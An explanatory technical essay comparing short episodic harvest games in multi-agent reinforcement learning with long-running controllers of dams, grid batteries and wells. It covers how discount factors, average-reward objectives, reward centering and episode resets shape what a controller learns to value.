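# Long horizons and cooperation: infrastructure controllers compared with episodic harvest games

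## Harvest games and infrastructure controllers compared

A harvest game is a computer simulation in which several learning programs gather a resource that regrows only if they leave some of it unharvested. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another, use these games to find out when self-interested learners start to cooperate. Each play is short and ends after a fixed number of steps. The resource then returns to its starting level and the programs begin again.

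Like the agents in harvest games, the automated controllers of dams, batteries and water pumps draw on shared resources. But these controllers run continuously rather than resetting after a thousand steps, and the organisations behind them may deal with one another for decades. Expected future dealings matter a great deal in the theory of repeated games, because a party that will meet its neighbours again has more to lose by cheating them. It is therefore an open question how far results from short games apply to these controllers.

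### Agents, policies and dilemmas

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes part of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase total reward. Designers usually set a training discount factor, γ, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now.

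An episode is a run of fixed or bounded length that ends in a reset, which returns the agents and the resource to their starting state. A continuing task has no built-in end and no reset.

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, yet each has some reason not to. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give the usual conditions for two players who each either cooperate or defect. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker). The game is a social dilemma when

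- R > P and R > S, so that joint cooperation beats both joint defection and being the lone cooperator;
- 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R or P > S, so that greed or fear gives at least one reason to defect.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, meets all of these conditions and gives players both reasons to defect.

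Cooperation in managing a river, however, takes many moves. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the same inequalities to whole policies, replacing one-off payoffs with long-run discounted reward, and call the result a sequential social dilemma. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, divide such dilemmas into two kinds. In a public goods dilemma, someone must give something up to provide a benefit for everyone, while a commons dilemma requires everyone to avoid depleting a shared resource. Harvest games are commons dilemmas.

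### The commons harvest game

The standard version comes from Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Agents walk around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. An empty apple site grows a new apple with a probability, at each step, that depends on how many apples still hang within two squares of it:

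| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait, if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

(The waits are calculated from the probabilities.) The top row makes the game a commons, because whoever eats the last apple in a patch gains one point but deprives the whole group of every later apple from that patch. The loss lasts until the episode ends at 1,000 steps and the orchard resets.

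Agents also carry a time-out beam, which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the removed agent cannot eat and the shooter has spent time aiming. Each agent learns on its own with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each possible action, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The default discount factor γ is 0.99.

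A single agent, alone on a small map, learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably. Groups went through three phases.

For roughly the first 900 episodes, a phase Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents moved more or less at random, ate the apples they bumped into, and left the orchard healthy. The group's total harvest was already close to the highest it would ever reach. Then the agents became good at finding apples. In this second phase, called tragedy, they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it ended slightly above its original level.

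In the third phase, maturity, the agents learned to shoot each other with the beam, not to restrain their own harvesting. As they used the beam more, fewer agents were in the orchard at any one moment, and those remaining could eat freely without exhausting it. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. When they gave it to only one agent out of twelve, that agent cleared a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the others depleted most of the remaining map. On maps with walled regions that were easy to defend, rewards became more unequal.

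The mature group still faced the dilemma. After 3,000 episodes, a policy that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the other agents did, yet the average return was highest when seven of the agents did not use the beam. This experiment supports the claim that sustainability recovered, but not the claim that the agents cooperated.

The harvest game is easily confused with Gathering, an older, related game that Leibo and colleagues introduced. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each apple grows back after a fixed delay however many others are left, so overharvesting cannot destroy the supply. A player defects by hitting its rival twice with a beam, which removes the rival for a set time and leaves the apples to the attacker. Agents learned to be aggressive where apples were scarce and were more peaceful where they were plentiful. As in the harvest game, episodes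 lasted 1,000 steps and γ was 0.99, but Gathering results are about competition for a flow of apples, because the players have no stock they could deplete.

Some recent Harvest studies still use 1,000-step episodes, as in 2017, but with newer algorithms. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trains ten agents for 10,000 episodes of this length with γ = 0.99. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, use seven agents and the same episode length. The harvest game in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instead divides each episode into five 400-step trials with the same hidden rules, and the simulation re-lays the orchard after each trial.

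These later versions also cast some doubt on the three-phase account. In Wu's baseline, where agents have the time-out beam but no reputation system, the average return peaks near 67 apples and then falls to about 50, and Wu describes no recovery. Map, group size and field of view all differ from the 2017 setup, so this result doesn't refute the account, but recovery through exclusion seems to happen only under some conditions. Mohamed and colleagues replace the time-out with a fine that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. A fined agent stays in the orchard and can keep eating, so a fine cannot reduce the number of active harvesters as the original beam did.

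### Three shared systems with separate operators

In infrastructure, the operator is the organisation whose interests are at stake, such as a utility or a farm, and the controller is the automated system that acts for it. Controllers don't have to learn, and many follow fixed rules.

Seven dams stand in a row on the middle Columbia River in Washington State. The upper two are federal. According to the Bonneville Power Administration, which markets the federal power, Douglas Public Utility District owns one of the dams below them, Chelan owns two and Grant owns the last two. Water that leaves one dam soon reaches the next. If an upstream plant holds water back to wait for a better price, the plants below may run short when power is most expensive.

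Petersen (2026), in *Collaboration Could Be a Win-Win for Cascading Hydropower*, reports a simulation of this cascade by the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Researchers ran the model once with all seven dams under a single plan and once with the dams split into four groups by owner or power marketer. The single plan raised total revenue by 3.3% and each dam's revenue by between 2.8% and 4.3%. This is good evidence that R > P in the notation above, but T remains unknown because neither run had one owner defecting while the others cooperated. The owners also have a long record of coordinating, so the 3.3% difference between the two model runs is not an estimate of the revenue lost today.

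Chelan PUD's *1997 Agreement for the Hourly Coordination of Projects on the Mid-Columbia River* (1997) shows how closely the river's dams coordinated. Each dam's control centre sent its requested output to a central computer, which added up the requests, divided the total among the dams to make the best use of the water, and sent each a correction. By default it did this every four seconds, though the parties expected slower corrections at the two federal dams. Hourly accounts recorded who had used whose stored water. The agreement replaced one from 1987 and ran for twenty years, to June 2017.

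The lower dams store a modest amount of water. The agreement capped the stored water of Grant's two dams at the equivalent of 26,297 megawatt-hours, and NOAA Fisheries' *West Coast Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Licensed Hydroelectric Projects* puts their joint capacity at 1,993 megawatts. With no inflow, they could run at full capacity for about 13 hours. Grand Coulee, at the top, holds far more water and can draw its level down by 82 feet.

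The operators' relationship has lasted longer than any of this. BPA dates their coordination to the Pacific Northwest Coordination Agreement of 1964, a wider pact with 17 participants by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's count. The Western Power Pool's *2023-24 Headwater Benefits Booklet* lists payments under the agreement, and Grant PUD's *2027 Contract for Open Market Sale of Priest Rapids Project Power* (2025) still includes it among the agreements that govern how the dams operate.

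**Batteries and flexible loads on one feeder.** A feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, has voltage and heat limits, and household devices tend to use it at the same hours. BSGIP, an Australian research programme on batteries and grids, warns that electric cars charging together could strain the local network. Geth raises the same worry about virtual power plants, fleets of home batteries controlled by one company, even though each battery may be harmless on its own. His example is a 10-kilowatt unit on an ordinary house connection.

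Australian networks have begun to address this with dynamic operating envelopes. ARENA's *On the calculation and use of dynamic operating envelopes* defines an envelope as a share of the feeder's spare capacity, expressed as upper and lower bounds on what a device or customer may import or export in a given time interval. The network company calculates the bounds and, as the market operator AEMO explains, customers accept them in their connection agreement. According to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, current practice mostly splits the capacity equally, which is simple but can leave some of it unused. Where such a limit binds, no household can take more than its share, which removes much of the dilemma but leaves room for dispute over how the shares are set.

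*Determining the Impact of Update Frequency on Operating Envelope Efficacy* (AEMO, 2023) examines how often to recalculate the envelopes, which is a design choice. Five minutes is a reasonable working figure. If Geth's 10-kilowatt battery held 20 kilowatt-hours (an assumed size), it would empty in two hours, whereas the households share the line for years.

**Wells on one aquifer.** Of the three cases, this one most resembles the game of Perolat and colleagues, who list groundwater basins among the real resources it is meant to represent. Every well draws on the same stock, and a farm that pumps less leaves water its neighbours can take. A pump controller might act every hour, but the stock responds over years or decades, and the farmers deal with each other for about as long as they hold the land. These timescales are orders of magnitude for a typical case, and real aquifers vary widely.

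A feeder is closer to Gathering. Its capacity is available again in the next interval however heavily the neighbours used it in the last, so overuse does not deplete a stock.

### Systems with a single owner

Many shared systems have only one operator, so they pose no dilemma between operators. Wesley Cole, who led the Columbia modelling, tells Petersen that a sole owner-operator has "a natural incentive to coordinate operations". This already applies to parts of the cascade, where Chelan and Grant each own two dams and have no reason to let one profit at the expense of the other. It also applies to a network company that runs its own battery on its own feeder, to the batteries inside one virtual power plant, and to a city that owns every well in its basin. Two controllers with the same owner can still work against each other, but that is an engineering fault the owner can correct by changing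 the controllers' objectives. The equivalent case in the harvest game is the lone agent that learned to tend its orchard.

### What a thousand steps amount to

A step in a harvest game has no length in clock time, so the comparison depends on the length we assign it. 1,000 steps last about 17 minutes at one second per step, and about three and a half days at five minutes per step.

| Setting | Control step | Time to drain or recover | Length of the relationship |
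|---|---|---|---|
| Commons harvest game | 1 step | 10 to 100 steps per apple, or never | 1,000 steps, then a reset |
| Mid-Columbia dams | 4 seconds, with hourly accounts | about 13 hours at Grant's dams | since 1964 |
| Batteries on a feeder | 5 minutes (assumed) | about 2 hours (assumed) | years |
| Wells on an aquifer | 1 hour (assumed) | years to decades | decades |

The two settings differ in how long an episode lasts relative to changes in the resource, as well as in clock time. An episode of the commons game is long enough for a patch to be eaten and regrow many times, or to die and stay dead for hundreds of steps. On the Columbia, 1,000 steps of four seconds come to 67 minutes, about a twelfth of the time it would take to empty Grant's two ponds. A simulated episode of that length would end before the operators could do much harm to the stock or learn much about the consequences.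 The twenty-year hourly agreement spanned about 158 million four-second steps.

The usual discount factor widens the gap. If a designer applied the harvest games' γ = 0.99 at every four-second step, a megawatt-hour saved for use one hour later would count for roughly one ten-thousandth as much as one sold now.

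## Discounted, finite and average-reward objectives

Setting γ is part of a larger decision. A learning algorithm needs a single number to maximise, so its designer has to choose how to turn a stream of rewards into one score. That rule is the algorithm's objective, and Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, set out the three in common use. Writing R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and E for an expected value, they are

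- the finite-horizon sum, E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ], for a run that ends at step n;
- the discounted sum, E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], with γ below 1 and no last step;
- the average reward, which is the limit of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]/n as n grows without bound.

The finite-horizon sum weights every step up to the last equally and ignores everything after it. The discounted sum gives each step less weight than the one before, and the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, but rewards after that still count. The average reward weights all steps equally over an infinite horizon, so the rewards in any finite stretch do not affect it.

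### One patch with one owner

Suppose a patch of orchard has a single owner, so nobody else's conduct matters. The owner can harvest with restraint and get 1 unit a step forever, or strip the patch and get 50 units now and nothing after.

| Objective | Restraint | Stripping now | Restraint is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over n steps | n | 50 | n ≥ 50 |
| Discounted sum | 1/(1 − γ) | 50 | γ ≥ 0.98 |
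| Average reward | 1 | 0 | always |

A designer who set γ = 0.95 would get a controller that strips the patch. Stripping is optimal at that discount factor, so the algorithm would not be at fault. The harvest games' usual 0.99 is high enough to avoid this, with an effective horizon twice as long as the patch requires.

The owner could also harvest with restraint for a while and strip the patch later. Under discounting, this never beats the better of the two pure plans, because restraint for k steps followed by stripping is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) + 50γᵏ, a weighted average of the values of restraint forever and stripping at once. Over a finite run of n steps, the best plan is to harvest with restraint until the final step and then strip the patch, for n + 49 units in all, unless the planner puts a terminal value on the state it leaves behind.

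Average reward favours restraint whatever the one-off prize. The answer would be the same if stripping yielded 50 million units.

### Gain and relative value

Theorists call a policy's average reward its gain, g. They pair it with a second quantity, the relative value or bias, h(s), which is the total amount by which rewards run ahead of the average or behind it, starting from state s:

h(s) = E[(R₁ − g) + (R₂ − g) + (R₃ − g) + …]

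The discounted value of a state splits into these two parts. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, build on a decomposition that goes back to David Blackwell's work of 1962:

discounted value of s = g/(1 − γ) + h(s) + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

On the patch, restraint has g = 1 and h = 0, stripping has g = 0 and h = 50, and the error is zero for both. Their discounted values are therefore 1/(1 − γ) and 50, as before. An extra unit at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) units today, so the discount factor determines how large a one-off sum must be to match a permanent gain. Under average reward, no finite one-off sum is large enough.

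Maximizing gain alone doesn't distinguish a policy that harvests with restraint from today from one that earns nothing for a million steps and then does the same, because both have a gain of 1. The usual fix is to choose the policy with the highest relative value among those with the highest gain. This excludes the idle policy, whose relative value is lower by a million. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) includes this rule in its definition of an optimal policy.

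But relative value only breaks ties between policies with the same gain. Suppose the owner can pay 50,000 units today to raise the yield from 1 to 1.001 units a step. The purchase raises the gain, so the average-reward criterion favours it, even though with five-minute steps the owner would take about 475 years to recover the outlay.

The best gain and its relative values satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation, given here in the form used by Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*:

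g + h(s) = the maximum over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[h(s′)] }

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the relative value of the next state.

For example, suppose a stripped patch has a 1 in 100 chance of growing back at each step. Set h(healthy) to 0 and try g = 1. For a bare patch the equation becomes 1 + h(bare) = 0.99 × h(bare), so h(bare) = −100. This is the yield the owner loses over the 100 steps a bare patch takes, on average, to recover. On a healthy patch, restraint is worth 1 + 0 = 1 and stripping is worth 50 − 100 = −50. The larger value equals g + h(healthy), so the equation holds and restraint is optimal.

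For the original patch, which never regrows, the equation has no solution because g would have to be 0 in the bare state and at least 1 in the healthy state. The best attainable average depends on the starting state, so a single value of g cannot describe both. Theorists usually exclude such problems by assuming that every state can be reached from every other under some policy (the communicating assumption). A resource that can collapse permanently violates this assumption. Restraint still ranks first under the average-reward objective in this case, but the standard guarantees for algorithms that learn to optimize that objective no longer apply.

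### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some critical value up to 1. Restraint is Blackwell optimal on the original patch, with a critical value of 0.98. A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, and it cannot idle for a million steps first, since the delay lowers the discounted return at any γ below 1. However, it still makes the 475-year investment, because when γ is close enough to 1, any permanent improvement outweighs the reward given up to achieve it.

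The critical value depends on how readily the resource regrows. If the stripped patch has a 1 in 100 chance of regrowing at each step, stripping does less harm, and the critical value rises to about 0.9897. A designer who knew the yields but not the regrowth rate could not tell whether γ = 0.985 was high enough. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the horizon a problem requires depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer rarely knows beforehand.

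### γ in calendar time

An operator's discount rate is annual, while γ applies per step. If a step lasts Δ years and the operator discounts at a continuous annual rate β, then γ = e^(−βΔ). *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives the same relation with the step as the unit of time. A 5% annual rate corresponds to β = 0.0488, and a year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so γ is about 1 − 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. This gives an effective horizon of about 2.2 million steps, or 20.5 years. With γ = 0.99 and the same five-minute step, the effective horizon is 8.3 hours.

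| Control step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | 1 − γ for a 5% annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds (mid-Columbia dams) | 6.7 minutes | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 minutes (batteries, assumed) | 8.3 hours | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 hour (wells, assumed) | 4.2 days | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

An owner who discounts at 5% a year would strip the patch only if that brought in more than 20.5 years' worth of yield at once. A controller trained with γ = 0.99 on five-minute steps would strip it for anything over 8.3 hours' worth. An engineer who switches a controller from hourly to five-minute decisions without changing γ makes it discount the future twelve times as fast, perhaps without meaning to.

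The same arithmetic can stop a controller from ever doing necessary work. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which discounting makes a planner fail to reach its goal, and they object that the discount factor has little engineering meaning. Suppose a leak costs 1 unit a step and a repair costs 150. With γ = 0.99, leaving the leak forever has a discounted cost of 100, so the controller never repairs it. Without discounting, the leak would cost as much as the repair after 150 steps, or twelve and a half hours at five minutes a step. Georgiev and colleagues propose that designers minimise the true cost in time or energy instead.

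### The training discount factor and the strategic one

The factor γ is a software setting, while the strategic discount factor δ describes the operator's real interests and combines time preference with the chance that the relationship continues. If an operator discounts at 5% a year and sees a 2% chance each year that its dealings with a neighbour will end, its δ is 0.98/1.05, or about 0.933 per year, which gives an effective horizon of 15 years.

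In the theory of repeated games, δ measures the patience of the parties who bear the gains and losses. Patient players can sustain cooperation, and there is also a folk theorem for players who care only about average payoffs. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes what a controller learns but not what its operator stands to lose if a neighbour retaliates. An operator with decades at stake also gains nothing from that long horizon if its controller learned with a horizon of 8.3 hours.

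In the harvest games, agents trained with γ = 0.99 may fail to cooperate because their training gave them a short horizon, even in a setting where operators with a δ of 0.933 a year would have good reason to cooperate. The reverse error is also possible when a designer gives a controller a very high γ to manage water well but the operator expects to sell the dam next spring.

### Why γ close to 1 is hard to train

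In practice, learning gets harder as γ rises, partly because of the term g/(1 − γ) in the decomposition above. This makes a value as high as 1 − 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ difficult to use.

Naik and colleagues show this with a loop of three states, A, B and C, in which the move from A to B pays 3 and the other two moves pay nothing. The average reward is 1. To choose well, a learner needs to know how much better one state is than another, and here the largest difference is only about 2 units.

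| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Relative value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the learner has to detect a difference of 2 between values near 100. If γ matched a discount rate of 5% a year on five-minute steps, the values would be above two million and the difference would still be 2. A neural network only approximates these values, and at that scale a tiny percentage error is enough to hide the difference that determines the best action.

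Naik and colleagues propose keeping a running estimate of the average reward and subtracting it from every reward before learning. This reward centering removes the large constant and leaves values close to the bottom row of the table. On small problems, they found that a centred learner could use a γ arbitrarily close to 1 without losing performance. Reward centering also protects against a shift in the rewards. If every reward rises by c, ordinary discounted values rise by c/(1 − γ) and the learner must relearn them all, but centred values do not change.

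Another difficulty is that computing values can be slow when γ is close to 1. Value iteration, the basic method when the designer has a full model, updates each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. In the worst case, each sweep through the states only multiplies the remaining error by γ. At γ = 0.99, 37% of the initial error can remain after 100 sweeps, and at γ = 1 − 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ the same share can remain after 2.2 million. Mustafin and colleagues show that convergence is often faster than this. If the problem has a unique best policy and that policy settles into a single recurring set of states, the error shrinks by a constant proportion even at γ = 1, where earlier analyses had suggested a much slower decline.

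Their result is for planning with a known model, but a controller that learns from experience also needs data. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) treat 1/(1 − γ) as one measure of a problem's size, alongside the number of states and actions, and warn that long planning horizons may require a prohibitive amount of data.

Numerical precision also limits how close to 1 a discount factor can be. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. With four-second steps, the discount factor for a 5% annual rate rounds to exactly 1, which makes the discounted sum of a steady income infinite.

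### Learning the average reward directly

An algorithm can drop the discount factor γ instead of pushing it towards 1. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) introduced one such method, differential Q-learning, in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps a table Q(s, a) that rates each action in each state, and a single number, ĝ, that estimates the best attainable average reward.

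1. In state s, take an action a, usually the one with the highest rating but now and then a random one, and observe the reward R and the next state s′.
2. Compute the error, R − ĝ + (the best rating available in s′) − Q(s, a).
3. Add α times the error to Q(s, a), where α is a small step size.
4. Add ηα times the error to ĝ, where η is a positive constant.

In the patch that regrows with a chance of 1 in 100, a learner starts with every rating and ĝ at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 1. If it first strips the patch, the reward and the error are both 50, which raises the rating of stripping and ĝ to 5. On the next step the patch is bare, so the reward is 0 and the error is 0 − 5 + 0 − 0 = −5. The rating of the bare state drops to −0.5 and ĝ to 4.5. Another bare step lowers them to −0.95 and 4.05.

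Each bare step therefore lowers the rating of the bare state. The next time the learner strips a healthy patch, that low rating enters the error through s′ and lowers the rating of stripping. If learning continues long enough, ĝ settles at 1. The rating of stripping ends 51 units below that of restraint, and the rating of a bare patch ends 100 below, as the Bellman equation requires. Only these differences matter, because adding the same constant to every rating doesn't change any choice.

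The proof by Wan and colleagues needs the communicating assumption, suitably shrinking step sizes, and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state. The last requirement is harmless when managing a queue but risky when managing an aquifer, because some actions could deplete it. On the original patch, a learner that tried stripping even once would leave no resource to continue learning with.

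The test was a queuing task in which customers of four priority levels, worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 units, wait for one of ten servers, and the learner accepts or rejects the customer at the front. Accepting everyone earns about 2.2 units a step, and the best policy earns close to 2.7. Over 80,000 steps, differential Q-learning typically improved from about 2.2 to about 2.6 while still taking a random action one time in ten, and it did well across a wide range of step sizes. An older method, RVI Q-learning, measures all ratings against a chosen reference. Its speed depended heavily on that choice. Good references tended to be situations that occur often under the best policy, and a designer would not know these in advance.

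Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, trace the idea to Anton Schwartz's R-learning of 1993, which predates both methods. R-learning has nearly the same update but revises its estimate of the average only after non-random actions. The paper also covers actions of unequal length. If an action lasts τ units of time, the learner subtracts ĝτ instead of ĝ, so ĝ becomes a reward per unit of time instead of per decision. That would suit a dam whose gate movements take different lengths of time, and it keeps a shorter control step from changing the objective unnoticed.

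Average-reward methods have long had weaker theory than discounted ones. A discounted update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together, which forces them towards a single answer. At γ = 1 the update no longer guarantees this. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) recovers a single answer by requiring the relative values to average to zero over the states the policy visits. The amount of data the method needs grows with the square of a measure of the problem's difficulty, as in the discounted case, whereas for most earlier average-reward methods it grew with the fourth power. The method evaluates a fixed policy but doesn't search for a better one. Its main version uses two independent runs of the same system. A real aquifer provides only one, but the paper also gives a single-run version.

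A long-run average can also hide a bad distribution, since a water supply that fails one day in fifty may have the same average as one that never fails. In *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rojas and Lee (2025) developed the first algorithms that learn the whole long-run distribution of per-step rewards.

### The argument against discounting

Naik and colleagues (2019) argue that in continuing tasks, discounting does not define a proper objective at all once a learner has to approximate.

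Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when the learner can use a table that can represent any policy. Large problems make such a table impractical, so the learner has to choose from a limited set of policies, which may not include an optimal one. For example, a reservoir controller that cannot tell a wet season from a dry one must apply the same release rule in both. If rule A has the higher value starting from a wet season and rule B has the higher value starting from a dry one, neither ranks above the other under this definition, and the controller has no best rule to learn.

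To rank policies by discounted value, the designer has to weight the states. Naik and colleagues consider weighting by the starting state and reject it, because a long-lived agent may never see that state again. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it, which makes the ranking independent of the discount factor γ. If the starting state follows the policy's long-run frequencies, the expected reward at every step is the policy's average reward, g, and the weighted discounted value is g(1 + γ + γ² + …) = g/(1 − γ). Since 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, this ranks policies by average reward.

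Ordinary algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than computing that weighted score, so γ does change the outcome. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between 1 unit at once and 2 units after five steps. It takes the 1 unit every time if γ is low and waits if γ is high. A high enough γ would produce the right choice, but the critical value is unknown and most algorithms become unstable as γ increases.

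Naik and colleagues themselves allow that discounting may have a place inside an algorithm whose real goal is average reward. Reward centering, which Naik and Sutton published with other co-authors in 2024, uses discounting in this way, with γ as a tunable parameter of the algorithm rather than part of the problem. Mustafin and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Grand-Clément and Petrik, who reduced average-reward optimality to discounted optimality. This result weakens the objection that the critical value is unknowable, at least where a full table is possible.

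A different reply comes from economics. For a utility with debts to service, the starting state deserves special treatment because it is today's reservoir level, and money is worth more the sooner it arrives. The discounted sum from today's state is a single number, so it can be used to rank any two policies, even when the set of available policies is limited. The policy that is best from today's level may not be best from next year's, so the operator might want to retrain. Still, this reply seems right for an operator that knows its own cost of capital. The 2019 argument is then an objection to using γ = 0.99 out of habit from episodic games, and a much weaker objection to discounting at an operator's actual rate.

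### Recent results in continuing tasks

Whichever objective the designer picks, the algorithm still has to learn it without resets. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five widely used algorithms on 21 continuing tasks adapted from simulated robots and Atari games. All five did badly with large discount factors. Reward centering improved all of them. On small problems it had removed the penalty for large discount factors entirely, but on these larger ones performance still declined as γ approached 1, though less steeply than without centering.

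The lack of resets also hurt performance. Wan and colleagues tested each algorithm on five robot tasks without resets, and on versions of those tasks that returned the robot to its starting position at random, with a probability of at most 1 in 100 per step. On a swimming robot, the best of these versions raised the final reward rate, measured against random behaviour, by 370% to 1,384% for three of the four algorithms tested.

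The experimenters found two causes. In a task where a robot must stand up, the agent got stuck in a poor posture and explored too little to leave it. The swimmer had the opposite problem, because its angle reading drifted to −50 radians, about eight full turns, and the network kept receiving values it had not received before. When the experimenters wrapped the angle to stay within one turn, the same three algorithms improved by 347% to 1,608% without any resets. Controllers of real systems have similar readings, such as running totals of water released, and an engineer can bound those without changing the reservoir itself.

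Wan and colleagues also tested algorithms on continuing tasks that kept some resets but counted the rewards that came after them. Algorithms trained on the continuing version of these tasks performed better on it than the same algorithms trained on the episodic version.

However, changing the objective can expose a faulty reward. Farrahi and Mahmood converted the soft actor-critic algorithm to continuing tasks by subtracting a running average reward and treating a reset after a fall as an ordinary step. On a one-legged hopping robot, the converted algorithm achieved a higher average reward than the original in most runs. The robot dived forward, fell over and let the simulator stand it up again, because diving is faster than hopping. In the episodic version, a fall ended the stream of rewards, which was enough to discourage falling. When they removed the constant reward for staying upright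 and subtracted 500 from the reward for each fall, the continuing version hopped as well as the episodic one.

Across their robot tasks, the continuing algorithm was less sensitive to γ than the episodic one, particularly when γ was near 1. But when they removed the timed resets on a simple arm that reaches for targets, most of the ten runs learned much more slowly or failed. The arm often stood still or jammed against its joint limit. Making the agent's actions more random whenever its performance stalled or fell helped, both in simulation and on a real robot. An operator would presumably want to confine this randomness to a simulator.

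## How endings and resets change behaviour

The single-owner patch yields 1 unit a step under restraint, or 50 units at once if stripped. An owner who does not discount future yields and knows when the run will end waits until the final step to strip it. Real stocks take time to drain, so the damage starts earlier. If the owner can take at most 5 units a step, stripping takes ten steps and has to start with ten steps left. The ponds behind Grant's two dams on the Columbia would take about 13 hours to empty at full output. A scheduler that put no value on water left at midnight would try to empty them by then, generating in the highest-priced hours of the day.

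The score does not reflect this damage because the simulator restores the patch after each episode. The owner of the original patch collects 1,049 units in each 1,000-step episode, which is 4.9% more per step than permanent restraint would earn. In 100-step episodes the advantage is 49%. If the simulator never restored the patch, the same policy would earn 1,049 units once and then nothing.

As Farrahi and Mahmood point out, a simulator can end an episode without restoring the physical state, or restore the state without ending the episode. An ending stops later rewards from counting, and a reset undoes the consequences of earlier actions. For example, an operator whose contract expires faces an ending without a reset, because the infrastructure stays as the operator left it.

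### Time limits and true terminations

Whether an agent should care about the end of an episode depends on what that end represents. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks with a real deadline, where only the reward earned before it counts, from tasks that continue indefinitely but are divided into episodes for training. Each reset helps training by giving the agent a fresh and possibly different starting point. For example, a walking robot reaches a true termination if it falls over in a task that ends with a fall. If the simulator stops the robot after 1,000 steps while it could still walk on, it has only reached a time limit.

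The difference matters because of how most algorithms learn values. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward it has just received to γ times its own estimate of the next state's value, and moves its estimate for the previous state towards that target. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. At a true termination nothing follows, so the target is the reward alone. Pardo and colleagues describe it as a common mistake to use the same target at a time limit. For tasks that continue, they recommend

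- target = r, at a true termination;
- target = r + γv(s′), at every other step, including the last step before a time limit.

Here r is the reward and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. They call the method partial-episode bootstrapping.

On the patch, with γ = 0.99, permanent restraint is worth 100. If the algorithm treats the time limit as a termination, the final step has a target of 1 for restraint and 50 for stripping, so the last step of every episode trains the agent to strip. If it bootstraps instead, which takes only a small change in the code, the target for restraint becomes 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while stripping stays at 50 because a bare patch has no future income.

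Pardo and colleagues used this method to train a one-legged hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. They also trained an agent to push a cube to a series of targets. Its training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. When tested over 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than an agent trained without bootstrapping at the limit.

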